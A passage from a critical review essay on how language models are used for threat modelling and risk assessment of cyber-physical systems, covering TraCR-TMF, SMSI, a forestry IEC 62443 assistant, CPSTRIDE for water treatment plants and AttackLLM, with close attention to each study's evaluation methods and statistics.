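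The classifier that Salek and colleagues describe has one output for each technique in the reference answers, so it cannot name any other technique until someone retrains it. It can still apply a listed technique to a flow where the experts had left it out, as it did with "create account", which the experts then confirmed for 11 of the 50 flows. Salek and colleagues take the accepted techniques as evidence that the model can go beyond its training, but all of them were already in the reference answers for other flows.

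The team also tested whether typos, bad grammar and changed wording in the input affect the results. Average F1 changed by between 0.4% and 8.9%, which the team regards as robust. But it ran this test on five inputs with zero-shot prompting, where baseline F1 was only 0.2 to 0.3, and did not test the fine-tuned model this way.

### The Colonial Pipeline case

Salek and colleagues chose the Colonial Pipeline attack as a case because they could compare TraCR-TMF's predictions with a real incident. In spring 2021, a criminal group broke into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, a major carrier of fuel on the US East Coast, through a remote-access account without a second login step. The group copied over 100 gigabytes of data, encrypted files and demanded $4.4 million. There is no evidence that it reached the industrial network, which the company disconnected to contain the attack.

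The pipeline's architecture is confidential, so the team assumed the standard Purdue layout. They applied the fine-tuned classifier without further training and passed the resulting techniques to a customised version of ChatGPT. They set the business servers as the target and a human user as the starting point, and the model returned three attack paths. The two experts found most of the techniques plausible but objected to some on every path. On one path they rejected three of the seven techniques, including firmware corruption, because there was no evidence of it in the real incident.

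The team concludes that TraCR-TMF captured the known events, because its paths include movement through the network, data theft and encryption. This kind of extortion usually involves these steps, though, and only one of the three paths included encryption. GPT-4o's training text very probably also included press coverage of the attack. The study did not compare the result with a plain chatbot's output for the same layout. The team picked a real incident so that it could verify the paths, but later acknowledges that this is impossible because the attackers' exact route is not public.

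### From a technique to a list of things to fix

TraCR-TMF's last step ranks what to fix. A public table links attack techniques to vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited, and the framework sorts these by severity. For one data flow in a reversible-lane system, the top entries include Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j logging library with the maximum severity of 10. Users have to check whether their lane system contains Log4j, and the team says this check can't be fully automated. Until users do it, the listed vulnerabilities may be irrelevant to their equipment.

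TraCR's *Semi-Annual Progress Report* (2026) describes a new web interface for the framework and "substantial reductions" in the expert effort required, but does not quantify the reductions.

### SMSI and the invented hospital gateway

*SMSI* (Radaideh and Khreis, 2026) avoids that problem by starting from the software a system contains. It is a project for a course on AI in cybersecurity at the University of Ottawa. The test system was invented, and no hospital has tried the method.

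The test system, MedGateway, connects bedside medical devices to a cloud service. SMSI takes as input a model of the gateway in SysML, a standard language for describing engineered systems in diagrams. The model contains nine components, each with a standard product identifier. An ordinary program looks these identifiers up in the National Vulnerability Database and finds 199 CVEs, including 65 for the Ubuntu operating system and 40 for OpenSSL, an encryption library. Miranda and colleagues had to compile a list of product aliases by hand for the same job. Radaideh and Khreis, whose model already included the identifiers, acknowledge that matching can fail when a model describes its components vaguely.

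The next step links each CVE to ATT&CK techniques. The last step matches those techniques to *security controls* (safeguards such as access rules or input checks) from a NIST catalogue of about 1,000. For the gateway's copy of Log4j, the lookup finds five CVEs, including Log4Shell. The linking step proposes techniques such as "exploit public-facing application", and the matching controls include access enforcement, input validation, boundary protection and protection against malicious code.

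SMSI records the whole chain, so an analyst can see which component and which flaw led to each recommendation. Practitioners who tried ASTRAL had asked for this kind of traceability, and it is the most useful part of SMSI's design.

However, choosing controls by attack technique loses information, because two flaws that allow the same technique lead to largely the same controls, whatever the software. The obvious remedy for Log4Shell is to update Log4j, but the four controls the students name do not include this.

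All nine components are also general-purpose software, such as a web server, a database and a login service. The students use infusion pumps connected to a gateway to introduce the problem, but their model contains no pump, so SMSI cannot identify a threat to the dose a patient receives.

### How accurately models map vulnerabilities to techniques

Radaideh and Khreis tried several methods for matching CVEs to techniques. One was Gemma-4 26B, an open language model from Google, which had no training for this task and saw no solved examples. It received the text of each vulnerability and the names of 214 techniques and returned up to five, in order. The other methods in this table rank techniques by how similar their descriptions are to the vulnerability's description. Of these, MiniLM is a small general-purpose model, and ATTACK-BERT is trained on ATT&CK.

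| Method | Vulnerabilities | Correct technique first | Correct technique in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 419 known exploited | 51.8% | 78.3% |
| ATTACK-BERT | 419 known exploited | 13.1% | not given in figures |
| Gemma-4 26B | 302 from an academic set | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| MiniLM | 45 known exploited | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| ATTACK-BERT | 45 known exploited | 2.2% | 26.7% |

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), working with companies including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, produced the reference labels for the known exploited vulnerabilities.

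Gemma's 51.8% and MiniLM's 11.1%, the best score among the text-comparison models on the small set, come from different tests. MiniLM got five of 45 cases right, and with so few cases its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 23%. Gemma's score is above that range, so its lead is probably real, but the size of the lead is uncertain. The tests also seem to have differed in more than size. ATTACK-BERT scored 13.1% on the other test, a rate that would give about six correct answers out of 45, but it got only one right on the small set.

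An answer counts as correct in this table if it includes at least one correct technique, but experts often assign several to one vulnerability. On the 419 vulnerabilities, Gemma's five proposals recovered 35.4% of the experts' labels. This figure is inconsistent with the others. If 78.3% of the vulnerabilities had at least one correct proposal, Gemma recovered at least 328 labels, which is 41% of the 806 that the students count. The error may lie in the number of vulnerabilities, since *A Systematic Approach to Predict the Impact of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Using LLMs* (Høst, Lison and Moonen, 2025) counts only 296 for 806 labels from the same source.

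Gemma's training text may also have included some of the answers, because the Center published its labels in February 2025, before Gemma-4 came out. The students do not discuss this. They also do not report how well a program would score by always naming the most common technique. It might score respectably, because Høst and colleagues found the labels very unevenly distributed.

For their third method, the students fine-tuned a security model called SecureBERT+ into a classifier of the same general kind as TraCR-TMF's. It reached a micro F1 of 0.757, but this score pools every decision about every technique, so it mostly reflects performance on common ones. The macro F1, which is the average of the separate scores for all 105 techniques and weights them equally, was 0.383, and at least ten techniques scored zero.

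Experts supplied few of the labels behind the 0.757 result. The students built most of their roughly 191,000 pairs of vulnerability and technique from a chain of public tables that link a vulnerability to its general type of weakness, that weakness to common attack patterns, and those patterns to techniques. In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, examined what this chain produces for 39,156 vulnerabilities from 2024. The median labelled vulnerability received eight techniques. One technique, which abuses the way a computer searches for programs, was implausibly assigned to 53% of them. In one case, a flaw that lets an attacker plant a script in a web page received techniques from two unrelated groups, "hijack execution flow" and "obfuscated files or information".

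The students cite these two groups among their classifier's best results, with F1 scores of 0.858 and 0.837. The 0.757 therefore mainly measures how well the classifier reproduces the tables, which an ordinary program can follow without training. The students also chose the classifier's cut-off on the test data, which inflates the score, though probably not by much with so many examples.

Scores are much lower when experts supply the labels:

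| System | Labels in the test | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier by Radaideh and Khreis | Mostly derived from tables | 0.757 |
| Classifier by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Experts | 0.410 |
| Language model with 122 billion parameters, tested by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Experts | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o-mini with solved examples, tested by Høst and colleagues: how an attacker exploits the flaw | Experts | 0.44 |
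| The same: what the attacker gains at once | Experts | 0.40 |
| The same: what the attacker can do after that | Experts | 0.08 |

The three studies used different test sets, so small differences between the rows are not meaningful. The later effects are hard to predict partly because vulnerability descriptions rarely mention them. Høst and colleagues also found gaps in the experts' labels. For one flaw, the experts listed no consequences, although MITRE's mapping guide lists several for flaws of that type.

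A ranked shortlist works better than a yes-or-no decision. The Luxembourg classifier's top five suggestions contained 67% of the experts' techniques on average. GPT-4o-mini's top five contained 73% of the techniques for exploiting the flaw. In a separate experiment, this share fell from 67% to 34% when the team removed the solved examples. TraCR-TMF also benefited from examples. An analyst could use such a shortlist but would still have to look for missing techniques.

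Bonhomme and Dulaunoy suspect that scores near 0.4 reflect a ceiling, because experts disagree about the right techniques. But their classifier was still improving as they added expert-labelled vulnerabilities, which is evidence against a hard ceiling. Adding up to 984 vulnerabilities labelled by a language model brought no reliable improvement, and adding all 984 reduced macro F1 from 0.177 to 0.151. Automatic labels may therefore be a poor substitute for expert ones, though a stronger model might produce better labels. None of these studies tested a leading commercial model of 2026.

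### Scoring the recommended controls

SMSI gets its controls mainly from another of the Center's tables, which links 470 techniques to the NIST catalogue. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Published Projects*, the table should help defenders see how their existing controls relate to attackers' behaviour. Radaideh and Khreis report a precision of 1.0 for looking up controls in this table, but that score is guaranteed because they also use the table as the reference answer.

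They then tested whether text comparison can recover the table's entries for 94 techniques. The best model, SecureBERT without further training, put a correct control first in 44.7% of cases and had one in its top ten in 79.8%. A simple method called TF-IDF, which compares texts by their distinctive words, managed 3.2% and 40.4%. A good result here could help with techniques that the table does not cover yet. Yet the formula for SMSI's combined score uses TF-IDF:

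control score = 0.72 × (1 if the table links technique and control, otherwise 0) + 0.28 × TF-IDF similarity

priority = control score × highest severity of the vulnerabilities involved

A control in the table scores at least 0.72, while one outside it scores at most 0.28. For the same vulnerability, controls in the table therefore always rank above those outside it, and the weak TF-IDF score determines the order of the controls in the table.

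The formula also does not account for where a component sits. Log4j on an isolated network gets the same priority as Log4j on the public internet, even though the SysML model includes three trust boundaries. The students call this the most valuable next improvement. No expert assessed the final list of controls for MedGateway, and the students give no timings to support their claim that SMSI replaces days of manual analysis. They plan a trial with working analysts.

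### Enterprise techniques for physical systems

Both studies describe their subjects as cyber-physical systems, but both use only ATT&CK's enterprise matrix. Salek and colleagues write that users could substitute the industrial matrix but did not test this themselves, and Radaideh and Khreis leave it to future work. The enterprise matrix suits the Colonial Pipeline case, where the attackers stayed in the office network. It suits the road systems less well, because an attack on a traffic signal or lane barrier can hurt people. Techniques for manipulating a physical process or suppressing its alarms belong to the industrial matrix, so neither system can propose them. The tests could not reveal this gap, because the reference answers also came from the enterprise matrix.

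If these methods were switched to the industrial matrix, retrieval could search its techniques straight away, but few-shot prompting and fine-tuning would need new expert-labelled examples. There is little to start from, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found only a small number of vulnerabilities with mobile or industrial labels in their expert sources.

Expert labels also go out of date. Bergeron and Robbins (2025), in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID*, point out that tools built on ATT&CK usually keep the version that was current when they were developed, while MITRE updates the catalogue twice a year. SMSI's labels follow version 15.1, while Bonhomme and Dulaunoy converted theirs to 19.1. When MITRE replaces a technique, a model that correctly gives the new identifier is marked wrong unless someone has updated the reference labels.

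## What practitioners said about a language model for forestry machines

Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, asked twelve people who write risk assessments for a living whether they would want a model's help, which agreement with a catalogue doesn't show. The team built an assistant on a small language model, used it to draft a risk assessment for self-driving forestry machines, and interviewed the twelve about both the draft and the assistant.

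*Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Autonomous Forestry Machines* (Gultekin and Lilja, 2024) examines a scenario from AGRARSENSE, an EU-funded project with 52 partners that develops technology for farming and forestry. In the scenario, driverless shuttles carry logs across a remote worksite shared with human-driven harvesters, while a drone looks for obstacles from above. The study grew out of a master's thesis. Gultekin and Lilja knew of no security standard written for such machines, so they used one from industry.

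### The IEC 62443 standard

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. Part 3-2 covers risk assessment during system design. Engineers divide the system into *zones*, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and *conduits*, which connect the zones. ISA, the professional society for automation engineers, describes an initial assessment that sets the scope and the zones, followed by a detailed one. Each zone and conduit gets a target security level, from SL 1 for the most basic protection to SL 4 for the most sophisticated. The target should reduce the risk to what the company tolerates, and ISA wants that limit to be consistent with the one in the company's ordinary safety assessments.

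In the greenhouse, the controller, sensors and vents might form one zone and the farm office another, with the cable between them as a conduit. The first zone would probably get the higher target, because a wrong setting there can kill the crop.

The standard also separates a system's core functions, its *primary assets*, from the components that make them possible, its *secondary assets*. Keeping the tomatoes warm is a primary asset, and the boiler is a secondary one. The forestry assistant had trouble with this distinction.

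### A small model on a local computer

Project documents were confidential, so the model had to run on the team's own hardware. The students chose Llama 2 7B, which has seven billion parameters, after finding that the 70-billion-parameter version did not fit in the available memory. They noted in 2024 that newer models of similar size already outperformed Llama 2 on some benchmarks, and Llama 2 is now several generations old.

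The assistant retrieved information from 33 PDF documents, including material on the project, ATT&CK techniques and an earlier IEC 62443 risk assessment from the railway sector, which served as an example of finished work. The ATT&CK material came from the enterprise matrix, as in TraCR-TMF and SMSI.

Retrieval also caused some problems. One participant found material about the railway where it should have been about the forestry project. Another thought the model might be confusing STRIDE with the verb "stride", which was possible because the students had converted all text to lower case.

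A complete risk assessment can run to hundreds of pages, so the students covered only the first steps: assets, threat actors, the likelihood of threats, and two attack trees. They wrote a separate prompt for each part, ran it at least five times and picked one answer. The paper calls the chosen answers the most representative, while the thesis also says the students selected the best ones. They then added the section headings and tables by hand. The participants therefore judged a document that the two students had edited, and a practitioner who ran the same prompts only once might get a worse result.

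### What the participants did

The twelve practitioners worked in security, safety or both, and had an average of 15 years' experience. Three had also taken part in an earlier round of interviews about what such a tool should do. The experts in that round wanted it to help find threats, discuss threat actors and severity with them, and check that nothing was missing. They also wanted it to follow a standard, explain its reasoning and ask for an expert's verification when needed.

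In the main round, each participant went through the generated document in an interview of 39 to 79 minutes. The students asked how complete and relevant it was, how it compared with assessments by human experts, and whether the participant would follow the model's suggestions. Participants then had 10 to 15 minutes to try the assistant on the forestry project with their own prompts, and filled in a short survey.

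The practitioners typed 65 prompts, 23 of which reworded earlier ones. The most common tasks were identifying primary assets and identifying threats, with seven cases each. The count for primary assets is unsurprising because the team had offered a prompt about them to get people started.

| Opinion | Participants out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The threat actors, primary assets and attack scenarios were correct | 7 |
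| Information was missing | 9 |
| Parts were inaccurate | 8 |
| Parts were too generic | 5 |
| The assessment was still useful and relevant | 6 |
| They would not trust the assessment | 6 |
| The model would be useful for reviewing an existing assessment | 9 |
| The model could be a sparring partner for creative tasks | 4 |
| They rated the assessment as trustworthy (survey) | 0 |
| They would use the model in their work (survey) | 10 |

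Participants liked that the document followed the structure of IEC 62443. Much of that structure came from the students, who decided which parts to ask for and wrote the headings. Participants found the content less convincing. The document had no description or diagram of the system and nothing about the hardware, and it did not name owners for the assets, which participants expected to see.

The list of primary assets mixed functions with use cases and physical parts. The damage and risk numbers seemed arbitrary, and often came with no explanation or one that made no sense to the participants. Yet seven participants accepted the description of the primary assets. The team had no reference assessment to compare it with, so the study shows that experts disagreed but not who was right.

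The generic parts listed assets such as "Software Component", which almost any system has. The document also assigned each threat to a single machine, although one attack can affect several cooperating machines on a worksite. But one participant with 30 years' experience thought a generic list could be useful, "because you may miss the obvious things as well".

The same participant called the document dangerous in the hands of someone who is not a security expert and "blindly trusts what it gives". Others said they would trust it more if it explained its definitions and calculations. The fourteen practitioners who tried ASTRAL similarly wanted to see where each score came from. Three of the forestry participants said that checking the output would add manual work.

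Participants also wanted the model to have more information about their case. One suggested an easy way to add documents about their own field, and another wanted the assistant to keep the conversation history. The assistant treated every prompt separately, so a complicated request had to include all its context in a single message.

Ten of the twelve practitioners said they would use the tool, though none found it trustworthy. These answers are consistent if they meant to use it for brainstorming or looking things up. The paper says they would use "our LLM", but the thesis describes the same survey result more weakly, as willingness to use a language model in some capacity.

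### Drafting an assessment or criticising one

Checking a language model's draft is different from checking its criticism. A person checking a draft has to verify every statement and also notice what is missing. Noticing a missing threat is harder because nothing in the draft points to it. The well-ordered headings may also make the draft look more complete than it is.

When experts use the model to criticise an existing assessment, they have already worked through the system. If the output flags that the assessment never mentions the drone's radio link, for example, they can check this and accept or reject the point. A foolish objection takes a few minutes to dismiss. If the model misses a gap, the assessment is no worse than before, provided that nobody treats the lack of criticism as approval. Generic answers also do less harm here, since a reminder of common threats is useful to someone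 who has spent weeks on the details.

Most participants preferred to have the model criticise a finished assessment, but an expert has to write that assessment first. This use therefore does the least to relieve the shortage of experts, which Gültekin and colleagues give as one reason for their work. An organisation with no security staff would need the model to draft the assessment, and that is the use most likely to mislead a non-expert.

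The support for the critic role is also weaker than nine out of twelve suggests. The document contained one example of the model reviewing an existing assessment, from the railway and shipping sectors. None of the ten kinds of task that the team recorded in the interactive sessions was such a review, so the participants were mostly judging an idea. The paper concludes that language models "can identify aspects overlooked by humans", but the team did not count how many real gaps the model found or how many of its objections were wrong. A simple test would be to delete known threats from a finished assessment and see which ones the model finds.

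A system for a narrower task provides somewhat better evidence on checking. In *A Two-Stage LLM System for Automated Compliance Checking*, Ahola, Ginzboorg and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini to check two internet-connected devices against part 4-2 of IEC 62443, which sets requirements for individual components. For each requirement, the model compares a checklist with the manufacturer's evidence and assigns labels, which a fixed rule turns into a verdict. The model also suggests what evidence is missing.

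The labels agreed across repeated runs 99% of the time, but consistent labels can still be wrong. The verdicts tended to be stricter than those of human auditors. Both devices were already certified at SL 2, so the extra failures are either false alarms or problems the auditors let through, and these initial results don't show which. Overly strict verdicts are safer than lenient ones, but someone has to review the extra failures. The suggested evidence was usually relevant but often far too detailed.

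### How much the interviews can show

Eleven of the twelve participants worked for RISE, a Swedish state-owned research institute, and one worked for Komatsu, which makes forestry machines. Two of the paper's authors, who supervised the thesis, also work for RISE. Colleagues may be reluctant to criticise each other's work harshly, although these participants criticised the document freely. Three of them had also helped set the requirements, so they were judging a tool built partly to their own wishes.

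All the results come from one project and one model, so it is unclear which complaints apply to language models in general and which only to Llama 2 7B. A current model would probably handle the arithmetic and the definitions much better, but it would still have to guess at the hardware if no document described it. The team recorded opinions but did not measure accuracy or the time saved. It also didn't compare the assistant with the same model without retrieval, or ask an expert to write the same sections independently. The evaluation of DefenseWeaver, a system for vehicle components, did compare machine and expert attack trees.

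### Comparing model and expert risk ratings

Iyenghar, Zimmer and Gregorio (2025) ran a more direct test, comparing a model's threat ratings with expert assessments for an embedded drive system, a motor drive with its own built-in computer. They used chain-of-thought prompting and EMB3D, a catalogue of threats to embedded devices whose countermeasures MITRE has mapped to part 4-2 of IEC 62443. The model's ratings were 81% accurate against expert assessments based on the standard, and they report "substantial agreement". *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, a survey by Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Atani (2025), lists the work as a four-page feasibility study.

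An accuracy of 81% is hard to judge alone. If experts rated 81 out of 100 threats as medium, a program that always answered "medium" would score 81% too. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The program that always answers "medium" has a kappa of (0.81 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0. "Substantial" conventionally means a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80. If Iyenghar and colleagues use the word in this sense, the model did far better than chance. But the result covers only one device, and the accuracy figure does not show whether the other 19% of ratings were too high or too low.

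*An Exploratory Qualitative Comparison of Human Expert and AI-Based IEC 62443 Risk Assessments*, a preprint from January 2026, compares initial risk assessments of an industrial control system by a language model and a team of experts. Both worked from the same system description and the same tasks, taken from part 3-2 of the standard. Their results differed in the threats identified, the priorities set and the coherence of the proposed architecture. Its conclusion is that the model may complement experts but not replace them. The forestry participants held a similar view, and both are qualitative judgements without scores.

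Assessments also vary with the choice of model. *AI-Driven Risk Assessment for Critical Infrastructure Based on IEC 62443* compares assessments from successive versions of one model, leading models from different companies and a more expensive model. The paper includes no human assessment in this comparison, so it can show where the models differ but not which one is right.

Two studies of general IT security found errors in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated the risk in 18 scenarios. Their average ratings were consistently lower than those of senior and specialist professionals, who put most scenarios in the medium-to-high range.

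*Prompting the Priorities* (2025) reports the reverse for 384 real vulnerabilities. The researchers sent over 165,000 queries asking several models to work through a set of decision questions about each vulnerability and recommend what to do. All the models tended to overstate the risk. Adding solved examples to the prompt generally helped, but only DeepSeek reached even "fair" agreement with the reference answers, and only on a measure that penalises near misses less than large errors.

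The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different. But they do mean that raising or lowering all of a model's ratings won't correct them. In a plant, a rating that is too low can leave a dangerous weakness unfixed, and one that is too high can stop production for an unnecessary repair.

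## Water treatment plants, physical intruders and generated test attacks

The forestry practitioners complained that the model's draft left out hardware. Many threat modelling methods have a similar gap, because they describe computers and the data that passes between them. A water treatment plant also has gates, pumps and chemical tanks that anyone inside the fence can reach. Elleman, Christian and Hale (2026), in *LLM-Assisted CPSTRIDE Threat Modeling for Critical Water Infrastructure*, had a language model analyse a drinking water plant using a version of STRIDE that covers such equipment. AttackLLM, a system from Newcastle University, focuses instead on a plant's sensors and controllers and uses language models to write example attacks for testing alarm software.

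### Intruders with keys and drones

Physical intruders are a problem for water companies. *Water & Wastewater Sector* (2025), a bulletin from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and WaterISAC, the industry's centre for sharing security information, describes a case from November 2022. An employee whom the utility had disciplined used a key and an alarm code to enter a remote pumping station and switched off the disinfection. The low-chlorine alarm was also off, so nobody noticed until the next morning, when colleagues restarted the equipment before the water quality suffered. A data-flow diagram might show the alarm signal, but it has no symbol for a gate, a key or a pump.

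The bulletin also covers a burglary in which thieves took copper and other equipment worth tens of thousands of dollars from a treatment plant. Staff had seen drones above the site beforehand, and the utility suggested in its report that the drones helped the thieves.

US water companies already have to consider such cases. A 2018 law requires every community water system serving more than 3,300 people to assess its risks from malicious acts and natural hazards, and to review the assessment at least every five years, according to EPA's *Baseline Information on Malevolent Acts for Community Water Systems* (2024). The assessment must cover physical barriers and chemical storage as well as computers. So CPSTRIDE fills a gap in methods from the software industry, but water companies' own assessments may not have that gap.

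### How CPSTRIDE changes STRIDE

The first version of *CPSTRIDE* (Elleman and Hale, 2025), presented in October 2025, uses 3D printing as its example. Each of the six threats in STRIDE violates a security property, as tampering violates integrity. CPSTRIDE widens the definitions of these six properties to cover materials and energy and renames two of them, but adds no new ones.

*Authentication*, which in STRIDE means proving who someone is, becomes *authenticity* and also covers whether a material is what it should be. In the greenhouse, a sack of fertiliser with the wrong contents would violate it. *Confidentiality* becomes *containment*, which a thief violates by siphoning off heating oil or by copying the records. The matching threat changes from information disclosure to *interception*. The other threats keep their names but include physical acts, so tampering covers sabotage with a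 spanner.

The diagram keeps the outside parties, trust boundaries, stores, processes and flows of a data-flow diagram, but each can now be digital, physical or both. It adds *links*, which are pathways such as pipes or radio frequencies, and *devices*, such as machines and sensors. The greenhouse boiler would be a device, the heating of the water a process, the hot water a flow and the pipe a link.

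CPSTRIDE also applies every kind of threat to every element, whereas STRIDE normally rules out some combinations. This prevents an analyst from skipping a physical threat, but it makes the list of threats much longer. Elleman and Hale list the extra time and complexity among the method's limitations, along with the ambiguity of applying every threat to every element.

### What Claude did and what the researchers did

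The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of a subject expert and worked with it over ten rounds, starting each new round in a fresh conversation with the cleaned-up results of the last. In the first four rounds, they and the model refined the CPSTRIDE rules, drew the plant diagram, listed its elements and chose a data format. The model then converted the diagram into that format, and in the last three rounds it produced the final plant description and the table of threats.

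The conversion went wrong in two independent attempts. Elleman and colleagues first blamed the model, but then found that it had copied a contradiction in their own material, where the diagram showed several control devices in a way that the written rules did not allow. They conclude that many apparent hallucinations start with inconsistent inputs, and that a model can help to expose these inconsistencies. However, they removed the contradiction by relaxing the rules, so some earlier errors no longer counted as errors.

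People designed the method, steered the conversations, traced the errors and judged the results. Elleman and colleagues say the model saved substantial expert time, but they give no timings, and supervising ten rounds also takes time.

### The drinking water case

For the case study, the researchers drew a typical drinking water plant rather than using a real site. Considering six kinds of threat for each of its 91 elements gives 546 combinations. The resulting table includes threats from aerial or underwater drones to 53 of the elements (58%). These threats range from spying on the site to damaging equipment and contaminating the water. The researchers consider underwater drones particularly dangerous because operators would struggle to detect them.

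They write that these threats "would likely remain invisible using traditional STRIDE analysis". This is plausible, since STRIDE has no category for a drone over a tank, but they do not report a STRIDE analysis of the same plant. Elleman and Hale compared the two methods for 3D printing, with an older Claude model as the expert in both analyses. The 58% also depends on how finely the researchers divided the plant. If they had drawn one outdoor tank as three elements, the share would have risen even though the danger was the same.

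The researchers checked the output themselves and mention no water engineer or utility who reviewed the table. They did not compare the table with an expert's list or count the wrong or missing threats. They do say that unverified model output cannot be trusted, and they published all ten conversations, so others can look for mistakes.

The table also doesn't tell a utility which threats to deal with first. EPA defines risk as

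risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

where "threat" is the chance that someone attempts the act within a year. Its guidance offers default values for this, based on incidents that US water systems have reported:

| Malicious act | Default chance per year |
|---|---|
| Armed assault, or deliberate contamination of the water | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Sabotage, or a major theft | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
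| Cyberattack | 1 (practically certain) |

On these figures, sabotage by an insider is at least a thousand times as likely as a contamination attack, with or without a drone. Contamination may still deserve attention because it could do far more harm, but CPSTRIDE provides no numbers for weighing the two threats, which a utility has to do.

EPA calls its May 2024 values a starting point. They may already be too low for drones, because WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Three Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Security Guidance Products* (2025) predicts that drones will "almost certainly" become a growing threat to infrastructure. The highest value still looks right, since EPA (2026) and three other US agencies warned in April 2026 that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting control equipment at water systems and had disrupted some of it.

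### A water plant built for experiments

An *anomaly detector* is a program that monitors a plant's readings and raises an alarm when they stop looking normal. Testing one requires recordings of both attacks and normal operation. Attack recordings are scarce because few operators will let anyone attack a working plant.

SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore, is a widely used testbed. According to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, it opened in March 2015 with funding from the country's defence ministry and guidance from its water agency. It purifies about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, using the same kinds of controllers and operator screens as a full-sized plant.

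Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, ran SWaT continuously for 11 days and recorded 51 sensors and actuators every second. The plant ran normally for seven days, and they launched 36 attacks of their own design during the other four. iTrust counts 41 attacks for the same period, perhaps because it includes some that had no effect. Because Goh and colleagues carried out the attacks on the plant, the recordings show what each one did to it. According to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), the SWaT data are still among the most widely used in research on industrial security.

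### AttackLLM

*AttackLLM* (Ahmed, 2025) used language models to produce more attack examples for SWaT than the experts had. The method depends on *invariants*, rules that hold whenever a plant operates normally. In the greenhouse, an invariant might be that the vents are shut while the boiler runs at full power. Engineers usually write such rules by hand.

In AttackLLM, one model infers the plant's rules from its recorded readings and another extracts them from the design documents. A third step checks the rules against the recordings. The models then generate attack patterns, each describing a way someone could make the plant break its rules. Ahmed used DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft Copilot, which ran on a version of GPT-4.

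The models generated 159 patterns for the whole plant, compared with the experts' 36, and Ahmed counts 120 of the generated patterns as valid. For the first of the six stages, the models reproduced nine of the ten expert patterns and added 20. Ahmed concludes that the generated patterns surpass the experts' in both quality and quantity.

Ahmed's checks for "valid" patterns did not include running them on SWaT, although the plant exists for such experiments. The checks compared the inferred rules with the design specifications, the patterns with the experts' attacks, and the two models' results with each other. The specifications can confirm a rule, but not that breaking it would do any harm. A match with an expert attack supports a pattern that was already known, so it can't support a new one. Two models that read the same material can also make the same mistake. By contrast, the DefenseWeaver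 team confirmed some of its results with a penetration test, and a study of a model power grid scored attacks by simulated physical damage. Ahmed also gives no reason for rejecting the other 39 patterns.

The inferred rules are uncertain too. Ahmed lists seven checks against the data for the first stage, and three of the rules did not pass. Ahmed attributes this to a lack of suitable examples in the recordings, which is a fair explanation if the situation never came up. But for two of the three, Ahmed says only that no recording shows the situation together with the expected reaction. The situation may have come up and the plant may have reacted differently, in which case the rule is wrong. The paper also gives two different values for one alarm limit. Only confirmed rules are supposed to go on to the next step, and it is unclear whether Ahmed kept to this.

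### Nine old patterns and twenty new ones

The match with nine expert patterns is AttackLLM's best evidence, since it shows that the models can produce attacks that specialists thought worth trying. But the models may not have produced them independently. Descriptions of the SWaT attacks have been public since 2017, so they may have been in both models' training data. The input may also have contained the experts' attacks, if the recordings included the four days of attacks. Ahmed says in the abstract that the method does not rely on existing attack examples, but writes in the introduction about analysing the actions that experts developed.

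The figure of 20 new patterns seems to be a count of table rows. The paper's tables for the first stage have 29 entries from the two models together, of which nine refer to an expert attack and 20 do not. Some of the 20 are repeats, either because both models list the same idea or because an entry closely resembles one that does refer to an expert attack. A few are so general that they would fit almost any plant. The number of distinct new ideas is therefore below 20, and the total of 159 may contain similar repeats.

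Ahmed also reports that some patterns are stealthy, meaning they would escape detection, but did not run a detector on them. The patterns are short text descriptions, whereas a detector works on readings that arrive every second. The study therefore doesn't show that the patterns improve detector testing, which was the reason for generating them.

### Over 100,000 patterns without a language model

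Ahmed had also worked on an earlier method for the same plant that uses no language model and produces far more patterns. It is called *association rule mining*, and shops use it to find products that customers buy together. Two numbers describe a rule of the form "if X, then Y":

support = records in which both X and Y hold / all records

confidence = records in which both X and Y hold / records in which X holds

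If the greenhouse heating is on in 200 of 1,000 records and the vents are shut in all 200, the rule "if the heating is on, the vents are shut" has a support of 0.2 and a confidence of 1. In the recordings of the experts' attacks, the method finds combinations of device states that occur together. Many of these combinations are normal, because an attack on one pump leaves most of the plant running as usual. The researchers therefore discard every rule that also appears in recordings of normal operation.

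Umer and Jilani (2021), in *Attack Rules*, arrived at 329,069 patterns in this way. Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, started with 835,020 and kept 117,960, almost two thirds fewer than the 2021 total. Both studies used the same plant and expert attacks, but the later one used a stricter filter, which treated a rule as normal if it appeared in even one second of the normal recordings.

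| | Patterns reported | Run on the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, experts | 36 | 36 |
| Ahmed, language models | 120 | none |
| Umer and Jilani, rule mining | 329,069 | none |
| Umer and colleagues, rule mining | 117,960 | 24 |

Rule mining produced almost a thousand times as many patterns as AttackLLM, but this is a poor measure of quality because redundant rules inflate its total. Suppose the office computer also happens to be on in those 200 greenhouse records. Then "if the heating is on and the computer is on, the vents are shut" is a second rule with a confidence of 1, although it adds no information. With ten such irrelevant facts, each of which a rule can include or leave out, one observation becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules.

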